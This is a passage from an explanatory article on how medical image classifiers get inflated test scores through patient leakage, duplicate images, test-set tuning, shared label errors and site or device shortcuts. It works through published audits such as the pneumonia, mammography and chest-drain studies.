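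Readers can check whether the methods section says that the researchers split the data by patient. They can also compare the number of patients with the number of images, because a large collection may contain few patients. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, propose a check for such data. They shuffle the diagnoses among patients, so that all of a patient's images still share one label but the label is unrelated to the disease. They retrain and retest the classifier after each of many shuffles. Their p-value is the share of shuffles in which the classifier does at least as well as it did with the real diagnoses.

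If images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a network can learn to recognise the patient and recall whatever label the shuffle assigned. It will then score well on meaningless labels, which exposes the leak. The check has little power when there are few patients. With three sick and three healthy patients, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the names of the two classes leaves the task unchanged, so the p-value cannot fall below 2 in 20, or 0.1. Wadduwage and colleagues also propose using the check to detect shortcuts. It can expose shortcuts that identify individual patients, but it would miss a stamp that accompanies the diagnosis, for the same reason that Wu and Zhang's random labels would have.

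### Finding copies

The same picture can also appear in both the training and test sets, perhaps resized, recompressed or mirrored. A common way to find copies is to reduce each image to a short fingerprint and look for near matches. This can fail badly for medical images. Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, so different X-rays can have nearly matching fingerprints. On the children's X-rays, one standard fingerprinting method flagged about 93% of the official test images as copies of training images.

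A more reliable method shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels and calculates the correlation between the two lists of 4,096 brightness values, x and y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average brightness of each image. An r of 1 means the images are identical apart from overall brightness and contrast. The cut-off has to be high because even unrelated chest X-rays correlate strongly. In the children's collection, the median test image had a correlation of 0.900 with its closest training image, but no pair reached 0.98.

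Three audits of the brain-tumour collection used this correlation and got very different counts for its 1,600 test images.

| Audit | What counted as a copy | Test images with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* | Correlation of at least 0.98 | 460 (29%) |
| Asare | Similar fingerprint and correlation of at least 0.95 | 569 (36%) |
| Duong and colleagues | The same kind of match, including mirrored and rotated copies | 1,269 (79%) |

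Most of the difference comes from mirrored and rotated images. Before searching for these, Duong and colleagues had linked only 757 test images to the training set. They found that 1,755 of the figshare slices appear in the collection two to five times, typically once mirrored in grey and once unmirrored in a colour format. The curator had described this version as free of duplicates.

Copies can also undermine a test on a second collection. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* found that the Kaggle collection contains about 83% of SARTAJ. Researchers who train on the Kaggle images and then report "external" results on all of SARTAJ are mostly testing on images they trained on.

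### What happened when researchers removed the leaks

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* removed 460 copied images from the test set, and balanced accuracy rose by an average of 0.009. Asare kept only the 773 test images that had no detected copy in the training folder and shared no known patients with it, and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of leakage. The first left many leaks in place. The sizes of the two folders suggest that its images were the release that Duong and colleagues audited. If so, at least 809 of the 1,140 remaining test images still had a copy in the training set. Many also came from patients whose images were in the training set.

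Asare's comparison changed the mix of image sources as well as the amount of leakage. Of the 305 test images that Asare traced to figshare, 296 came from patients who were also in the training folder, so the comparison excluded all 296. The six main networks had correctly classified at least 98% of the figshare images, compared with 80% to 85% of those from SARTAJ. Removing the 296 images would therefore have lowered overall accuracy by nearly one percentage point even if the patient overlap had no effect.

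Duong and colleagues show how misleading such a comparison can be. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images had no copy in the training set and came from no patient known to be in it. Their fine-tuned networks classified 30% to 37% of these correctly. But 74 of the 87 were gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from an archive that had supplied none of the training gliomas, so much of the drop in accuracy could be due to the unfamiliar source.

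Duong and colleagues got a better estimate of the effect of leakage by training the same networks on the same images, divided in two ways. The looser division kept only unmirrored copies of an image together. The stricter one also kept together mirrored and rotated copies and all images from a known patient. Under the stricter division, fine-tuned networks lost 3.3 to 3.6 points, and classifiers built on unchanged pretrained networks lost 3.3 to 7.8. The fine-tuned networks' losses were concentrated in images that, under the looser division, had a copy or another image from the same patient in the training data. For the 750 images with no such link, the change was small and could have been due to chance. This is good evidence that the losses came from removing leakage. Because of these results, Duong and colleagues withdrew their earlier estimate of less than half a point, which came from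 comparing leaked with clean test images.

After this correction, the fine-tuned networks still scored about 94%. That figure is free of the known leaks, but most tumour-free images come from a different archive than most tumour images, and dividing the collection differently can't change that. To fix this, researchers would need tumour-free scans from the archives that supplied the tumour images.

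### Signs that the test set was used for tuning

The official tuning set for the children's X-rays contains only 16 images, so a single image changes accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. Choosing settings sensibly takes more images, and researchers could easily take them from the test set. A reader should therefore check whether a paper states which images were used to choose the threshold, the stopping point and the final version. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* sets aside 770 images from the training pool for these choices.

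They then measured how much they could have gained by cheating, that is, by using the test labels to choose the classification threshold. Moving from the default threshold of 0.5 to the one that worked best on the tuning images changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average. Using the test labels instead would have added another 0.083. Part of that gain reflects differences between the tuning and test sets, since a threshold that suits one group of patients may not suit another.

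Asare found that even careful use of test data can raise a score. The study combined six networks by fitting a small model that weighs their outputs. The combination scored 95.75% on the test set when this model was fitted on the tuning images. Asare also fitted the model on four fifths of the test set at a time and scored it on the remaining fifth, keeping each known patient's images, and copies of an image, in the same fifth. Accuracy rose to 97.50%, or 28 more correct images, although the model was never scored on an image it had been fitted on. It had learned how the test folder as a whole differed from the training folder. A hospital could not make this adjustment until it had labelled cases of its own.

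Such gains can be larger than the differences between networks that papers report as progress. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* reports an AUC spread of 0.026 among its eight pretrained networks, but the AUCs it lists run from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. Training the whole network instead of only its last layer changed AUC by 0.044 on average and by 0.103 at most. By the listed AUCs, the training method mattered less on average than the choice of network, although the study concludes that it mattered more.

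The study makes a stronger case that the choice of threshold matters. Changing a threshold cannot change AUC, so the fair comparison is in balanced accuracy. The eight networks differed by only 0.060 on that measure, and the average effect of choosing a threshold was 1.5 times as large. A reported gain of 0.05 in balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a new network is better if the paper does not explain how the thresholds were chosen.

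### Label errors that both sets share

A test score measures how often a classifier agrees with the recorded labels. When some labels are wrong, the effect on the score depends on whether the errors are related to anything visible in the images. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a classifier that always gives the true diagnosis scores 90%, and nothing in the images would allow another classifier to do better. But suppose the wrong labels all belong to patients with some visible feature, such as an old rib fracture, in both the training and test sets. A network can then learn the labeling errors along with the disease and score 100%, while the classifier that always gives the true diagnosis still scores 90%. Adding more test images with labels from the same source would not correct this ranking.

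In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) found errors of this sort in ChestXray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Its creators had labelled the X-rays using a program that searched the radiology reports for keywords. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 X-rays for each label and judged whether the finding was there, first by a lenient standard and then by one closer to ordinary practice. The table shows the share of labels that were correct.

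| Label | Creators' estimate | Lenient reading | Clinical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | none given | 14% | 10% |

The creators' estimates measure how well the program reads reports, but reports often leave out findings that are visible in the image. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or omit a finding that the referring doctor already knows about.

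The emphysema label failed for a different reason. The program confused two conditions that share a word. Emphysema is a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs, but 86% of the X-rays with this label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A network trained on these labels could fail silently, as Oakden-Rayner puts it. It could learn to detect air under the skin and, because the test labels contain the same confusion, be marked correct on up to 86% of the "emphysema" cases without detecting the lung disease in anyone.

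Labels made by people can also have the same errors in the training and test sets. For MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays, radiologists at Stanford marked each study normal or abnormal as they read it. Oakden-Rayner found that they had marked 92% of the studies with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Many may have taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. If a classifier were trained and tested on these labels, missing arthritis in older patients would lower its test score only slightly.

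Oakden-Rayner worked alone, from shrunken images, and did not know whether a patient had a fever, so some of the disagreements may not be errors in the labels. But a later check by Rafferty and Rajan supports the general finding. They asked two radiologists to review labels from two other large chest X-ray collections and found substantial disagreement. In one example, the labelling program recorded pneumonia even though the report said there was nothing to suggest it.

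Searching for copies also reveals some label errors. In the brain-tumour collection, Asare found ten pairs of near-identical images with different diagnoses, so at least one label in each pair is probably wrong. Duong and colleagues found 13 images labelled as pituitary tumours that the original figshare investigators had recorded as meningiomas, another type of tumour.

These checks find only scattered mistakes. To find mistakes that the training and test labels share, somebody has to label the test images by a different method from the one used for training. Oakden-Rayner recommends that experts label them by looking at the images. The training labels can stay as they are, because a network that has learned their mistakes will now lose points for them. Expert time is expensive, so such test sets tend to be small. MURA's test labels are the majority vote of three radiologists on 207 studies.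 By Hoeffding's bound, an accuracy measured on 207 independent cases has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. That is imprecise, but even a precise score against the original labels could not have revealed the missing arthritis.

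## Finding what else in the images predicts the diagnosis

Correcting the labels in a test set does not remove shortcuts from its images. To find a shortcut, someone judging a classifier has to check what else in the images correlates with the diagnosis. The search has four steps.

1. List traits that might be shortcuts, such as the hospital, the department, the scanner, the patient's age and sex, and any markers on the image.
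2. Check whether each trait predicts the label, by comparing the prevalence of the disease among images with and without the trait.
3. Check whether the image reveals the trait, by training a separate network to recognise it.
4. Score a baseline that receives no anatomy. This can be a rule based only on the hospital, or a network trained on images from which the researchers have erased the body.

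A classifier can use a trait as a shortcut only if the trait predicts the label and can be detected in the image. The baseline, which predicts the label from the trait alone, gives the score a classifier could get from that trait without detecting the disease. The file-only predictor that did so well on the children's X-rays was one such baseline.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues took most of these steps in the founding study of the problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

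| | Mount Sinai | NIH Clinical Center | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 | 39 |
| Prevalence | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The researchers give two reasons for Mount Sinai's high figure. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling program was also more liberal, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. So the hospital predicted the label partly because its patients were sicker and partly because the label meant something different there.

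Zech and colleagues trained separate DenseNet-121 networks on Mount Sinai's X-rays, on NIH's, and on both together. They kept each patient in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and used all of Indiana's X-rays for external validation. The table gives the AUC of each network on each test set.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
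| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Reporting only the 0.931 would have made the classifier look excellent. But within each hospital, the jointly trained network did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's images. It outscored the other networks at Indiana, so pooling the training data may have helped. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes the score there imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885).

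Another network, trained to recognise the hospital system, correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Radiology technicians put a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but cropping out the corners would not have hidden where an X-ray came from.

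### How high a score the hospital alone can produce

Consider a rule that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a score of 1 and every NIH X-ray a score of 0. Let TPR be the share of diseased cases that come from Mount Sinai, the high-prevalence site, and FPR the share of healthy cases that do. In a random pair of one diseased and one healthy case, the diseased case has the higher score with probability TPR(1 − FPR). The two tie if they come from the same hospital, which has probability TPR·FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR). Since ties count half,

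AUC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR·FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia X-rays, so the rule's TPR is 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 other X-rays, so the FPR is 0.201. The rule's AUC is (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2, or 0.857. Zech and colleagues calculated it on only the test X-rays and got 0.861. The network trained at Mount Sinai, which used the images themselves, scored 0.862 on the same test set.

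The same way of counting explains how a pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC at either hospital. About 73% of the pairs in the pooled data match a pneumonia from Mount Sinai with a healthy case from NIH. Another 18% are pairs within Mount Sinai, 7% are pairs within NIH, and 2% match a pneumonia from NIH with a healthy case from Mount Sinai. Imagine a network that scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and that ranks patients within each hospital exactly as well as the jointly trained network did. It gets all of the 73% right and all of the 2% wrong, so its AUC is

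0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93

That is almost exactly the published 0.931. The real network may not have separated the hospitals so completely, but the calculation shows that the pooled score is no evidence of skill beyond the 0.805 and 0.733. Subtracting the baseline from the pooled score would not isolate the network's skill. The AUC within each hospital is a better measure, because every patient there has the same value of the trait.

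Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but knowing the department is nearly useless for ranking patients by their risk of pneumonia. The formula gives a rule based on department an AUC of only 0.51, because about 93% of these X-rays came from the wards and the two prevalences are not far apart.

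### Changing the prevalence at each hospital

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in more than how common pneumonia is, so the pooled results alone do not show that the difference in prevalence led the network to use the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues tested this by sampling five new cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept overall prevalence at 5%, with the same prevalence in men and women, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below applies the formula to each cohort.

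| Prevalence at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC of a rule based on the hospital | Network's AUC on pooled test data | Network's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had the same prevalence, the network did about equally well on the pooled test data and at Indiana. Making the prevalences unequal, in either direction, raised the score on the pooled data and made it significantly higher than the score at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the increase came from the network using an image's source hospital to predict the diagnosis.

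The evidence that the imbalance also made the network worse at Indiana is weaker. In the most extreme case, the AUC there fell from 0.732 (95% interval 0.645 to 0.819) to 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730), but the intervals overlap. The paper's significance tests compare internal scores with external ones, not the Indiana scores with one another.

### Mammograms from two countries

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, found the same pattern in breast cancer. Their screening test set had 11,593 American exams with 102 cancers (0.9%) and 1,880 British exams with 590 cancers (31.4%), far more than ordinary screening would find. Their first network had an AUC of 0.945 on the pooled exams, but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. By the formula above, a rule based only on the country would have reached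 0.876 on the pooled exams. A network trained to recognise the country from the images had an AUC of 0.954.

Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox. It is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combined data show a pattern that the separate parts do not. They reproduced it with two invented datasets, one with 20% positive cases and the other with 80%. The classifier had an AUC of 0.7 on each. When they added a large constant to all the scores in the second dataset, the pooled AUC rose to 0.85, although the ranking of patients within each dataset did not change. Raising the scores where the disease is rarer instead makes the classifier look worse than it is.

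They then changed the training data. In one version they sampled cancers and healthy exams equally from the two countries. In another they also left out diagnostic exams, which women have after a symptom or a suspicious screening result.

| Training data | AUC, American exams | AUC, British exams | AUC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Countries balanced | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
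| Countries balanced, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

Pooled AUC reverses the order of the three networks, so a hospital choosing by it would have picked the network that was worst in both countries. The American figures are uncertain because they are based on only 102 cancers, and the intervals for the first and last networks overlap.

The paradox also appeared within the American data when diagnostic and screening exams were combined. Cancer was present in 10.2% of diagnostic exams and 0.9% of screening exams. The balanced network had an AUC of 0.903 on both kinds together, but 0.862 on diagnostic exams alone and 0.861 on screening exams alone. A classifier can score well on such a mixture by recognising which women a doctor was already worried about.

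For the baseline without anatomy, Tsue and colleagues erased the breast from every image and left only the view markers, small printed labels that give the side and angle of the picture. A network trained to predict cancer from these labels reached an AUC of 0.691 on the American exams and 0.542 on the British ones. American images without a marker showed cancer about twice as often as images with one. By the formula, using only the absence of a marker to predict cancer would give an AUC of about 0.59 on single images from the American test set. The network may have done better because it combined several images from each exam, or because the markers themselves varied. Tsue and colleagues removed everything outside the breast before training the three networks in the table, so the markers cannot explain those scores.

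The scanner was harder to deal with. In both countries, exams from the newer of two scanner models showed cancer more often, and a network could tell the models apart with an AUC of 0.978. There was no AUC paradox, since the pooled AUC did not exceed both of the single-scanner AUCs. But the cancer classifier was better at separating cancers on the newer scanner from healthy exams on the older one than at separating cancers on the older scanner from healthy exams on the newer one. The AUCs differed by 0.083 in the American data and 0.102 in the British data. The classifier therefore seems to give higher scores to exams from the newer scanner, although the American test data included only 14 cancers from the older one.

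### Traits of the patient

A shortcut can also be a fact about the patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to recognise such facts in X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. The AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.97 for a pacemaker and 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more. Age was harder to predict in this group, with an AUC of 0.72 for whether a patient was at least 63. In two much larger public collections, the AUC for age was 0.90 and 0.95.

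In one of those collections, networks also predicted whether a patient was married (AUC 0.65) and whether Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, covered their care (0.70). Jabbour and colleagues found that the patient's age alone predicted marriage with an AUC of 0.58 and Medicaid with 0.70, and they suspect that the networks were estimating age from the bones. A network that predicts one trait may therefore be detecting another trait that is correlated with it.

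They also trained networks on data in which such a trait, for example a patient's sex, always matched the diagnosis, and then tested them on patients in whom the two were unrelated. For heart failure, the AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained without the link. For pneumonia, it fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in one public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other. Linking the diagnosis to pacemakers caused no such fall, but few patients had one, so that estimate is imprecise. These figures show how networks can behave when a shortcut is available, but they do not predict how far an ordinary classifier's AUC would fall, because real data seldom contain a perfect link.

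Another way to look for hidden traits is to train a network to predict something the images cannot plausibly show. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) did this with more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project. Their networks achieved an AUC of 0.63 for predicting whether patients avoided refried beans and 0.73 for predicting whether they avoided beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers' statement that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

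The likely explanation is that diet differs between groups of patients whom the X-rays do distinguish. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that members of the same team had already predicted the clinical centre from knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy. Networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Without the test on beer drinking, an AUC of 0.73 for a new disease marker in the knee would look like a modest discovery.

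### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a big collection of images, often without diagnoses. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each disease, the developers train a small classifier on the embeddings instead of training a whole network. If the embeddings reveal which hospital an image came from, every classifier trained on them could use that information to predict the diagnosis.

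In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology models, which process images of stained tissue slices. They used 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. All ten models' outputs contained information about which centre an image came from. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's output identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. Some images may have shown too little tissue to reveal the cancer type, which would lower the second figure. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes differences between centres to staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory routines.

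To compare the two kinds of information, de Jong and colleagues found the 50 images whose embeddings were most similar to each image's. They divided the total number that showed the same cancer type by the total number that came from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. They also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image the most common diagnosis among its nearest neighbours. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours that caused a mistake would come from the misclassified image's centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. This is better evidence than the recognition test because it connects the centre to errors in diagnosis.

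Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 pathology models and found none fully robust to differences between medical centres, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings still left performance drops between centres.

The result is even clearer for blood-cell images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 models on images from four scanners, with the same mix of white blood cells from each so that the mix could not reveal the scanner. Simple classifiers identified the scanner with an average accuracy of 99.7% and distinguished five cell types with 89.1%. Among cells of a single type, they still identified the scanner with 99.0% accuracy.

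Training a model on other data may not remove these signatures, because the site can be predicted even with an untrained network. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) compared three networks on brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites: one trained on about 41,000 brain scans, one trained on CT scans, and one of the same design that still had its random starting numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores for predicting the site were 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96, respectively. Rahbar then shrank each scan to a grid of 12 by 12 by 12 points and gave it directly to a simple classifier, which also scored 0.95. No clinical or demographic trait scored above 0.41 with any of the three networks.

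The site information was therefore already in the scans, and it was still detectable after they were shrunk to 1,728 numbers. Differences in age, sex and diagnosis between the people at each site explained little of it, since at least 95% of the site score remained after Rahbar removed their effects. Unrecorded differences, such as how much patients moved, could still contribute. Developers who report that their model encodes the hospital should repeat the test on an untrained copy and on the raw images, as Rahbar recommends, because they may otherwise attribute a property of the scans to the training.

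### What recognising a trait cannot prove

These recognition tests all use a classifier trained to find the trait, but a classifier trained to find the disease might ignore the same information. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) distinguish a trait's detectability (its visibility in the image) from its utility (its value for predicting the diagnosis).

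Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and builds a picture from the sound waves the tissue gives off. Bender and colleagues used images of the calves of 295 people, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two devices of the same commercial model. The researchers corrected for broken sensors, noise and other known differences, but a network could still identify which device had produced an image with an AUC of 1.0. Given all the laser wavelengths, it reached 0.98 on patches of tissue 3 millimetres across.

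They then trained classifiers to detect the disease. In one training set, the correlation between device and disease had a magnitude of 0.5, as it would if one device supplied 75% of the diseased images and 25% of the healthy ones. By the formula, a rule based only on the device would have an AUC of 0.75. The disease itself was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, so the network could score nearly as well by recognizing the device, which was much easier. The resulting classifier did well only on test sets where device and disease were linked in a similar way or more strongly. Its specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two devices, and its sensitivity by 31.

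In the other training set, device and disease were unrelated. The device was just as recognisable as before, but the classifier's AUC stayed stable however the researchers linked device and disease in the test set. Its sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between devices. Even in this classifier, the early layers carried more information about the device than about the disease, but this seemed to have little effect on its decisions. The two devices were slightly different versions of the same device model, so devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart. That would not change the main finding that a network can carry information about a trait without relying on it.

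Rahbar's results also support this. A network outlined brain structures using features that strongly revealed which site a scan came from. At sites that had supplied none of its training scans, its outlines had an overlap of 0.84 with the reference outlines. When Rahbar removed the site information from every layer, the overlap fell to 0.18. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information left it at 0.83. The features that revealed the site also carried information about anatomy, so removing every trace of the hospital from a classifier could remove the information that makes it useful.

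To find out whether a classifier uses a trait, such as the patient's hospital, one has to look at its output. It is better to compare scores between patients without the disease at two hospitals than between all patients, because even a perfect classifier would give higher average scores where more people are sick. Tsue and colleagues found that their first network scored the British exams higher both among women with cancer and among women without it. Such a difference might still have another cause, because patients without the disease at one hospital might have other conditions that resemble it. Jabbour and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using test patients in whom trait and diagnosis were unrelated, and then calculating how well the disease score predicted the trait. A high AUC for the trait and a low one for the disease indicate a shortcut.

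Researchers can also leave an important trait off the list. After their experiment, Zech and colleagues looked through the images by hand and learned that Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. A list of scanner models would not always help. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), one site in Beijing had scanned people in three batches with identical scanners and settings, yet the third batch formed the most distinct cluster. If researchers remove a known shortcut, a network may start using an unknown one. When the Dartmouth Health researchers prevented their knee networks from using one trait, the networks learned to use another that they had not used before.

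## Re-testing on cases where the shortcut gives no help

Someone who suspects that a classifier uses a shortcut can score it again on images where the shortcut does not help. If the score holds, the classifier probably does not depend on that shortcut. A lower score suggests that it does, though the new images may also be harder for other reasons. Most of these tests need no retraining, only a record of which test images have the suspected trait.

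### Four ways to choose the images

| Design | What the researchers do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Score images with the trait and images without it separately | One recorded trait, with enough diseased and healthy cases on both sides |
| Matching | Pair each diseased case with a healthy one that has similar traits | Several traits that tend to occur together, such as age, symptoms and scanner |
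| Balancing | Select images so that the trait is equally common in diseased and healthy cases | Comparing classifiers or training methods by a single score |
| Inverting | Select images so that the trait mostly accompanies the wrong diagnosis | Finding out whether a classifier uses the trait at all |

For a single trait, one formula connects these designs. An AUC counts pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. Let a be the share of diseased images with the trait, and b the share of healthy images with it. In a(1 − b) of the pairs only the diseased image has the trait, so the shortcut helps. In b(1 − a) of them only the healthy image has it, so the shortcut misleads. In the remaining pairs both images have the trait or neither does, and it makes no difference. If A is the AUC within each kind of pair,

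AUC = a(1 − b)·A(helps) + b(1 − a)·A(misleads) + [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]·A(same)

For the marker-reader, A is 1 when the shortcut helps, 0 when it misleads, and 0.5 when it does neither. On the original test set (a = 0.95, b = 0.05), the shortcut helps in 90% of the pairs and misleads in 0.25%. The AUC is 0.95 on this set, 0.5 on the balanced set and 0.05 on the inverted one.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

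A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a network trained on ChestXray14, the American collection whose labels Oakden-Rayner had also examined. A radiologist noted which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

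The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if it isn't, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

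The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The paper does not explain why the reported overall AUC differs.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication that is easier to interpret. Two data science students labelled drains in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Each test set had 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The networks' AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothoraces had drains, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81, the average of the two, when half did. On ChestXray14, the same networks had an AUC of 0.81 when the pneumothoraces had drains and 0.66 when they didn't.

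These gaps alone do not prove that the networks used the drain. Doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. In that study, networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax, a difference that pneumothorax size cannot explain.

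Olesen and colleagues also used drains to explain why earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Among CheXpert patients with drain labels but no pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The difference in AUC between the sexes was significant on a test set with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). The drain labels are uncertain, though. According to the labels the researchers used, 43% of women and 50% of men with pneumothorax in ChestXray14 had drains, far below the 80% in the original study's test set.

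### Looking for subgroups that nobody has labelled

Someone has to notice the drains before they can split results by drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups within a label, and describe three ways to find them.

In schema completion, experts list the possible subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. On MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays, a network detected abnormal images with an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for those with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. A hip-fracture detector from Adelaide had a sensitivity of 98% overall but 90% on 38 subtle fractures. Schema completion misses any subgroup the experts do not think of.

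Error auditing means looking through a classifier's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist discovered the drain problem this way, after seeing that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain. An auditor may overlook a rare subgroup because it produces few mistakes, even if those mistakes are serious.

In algorithmic measurement, a computer groups the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts images into a chosen number of groups by how similar their features are inside the network, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothoraces in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. The method failed on MURA, where the rates of hardware and joint disease differed between the two groups by only 3 and 4 percentage points, although the network's AUCs for these subgroups were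 far apart. Failing to find a problem by clustering is therefore weak evidence that the network performs well on every subgroup.

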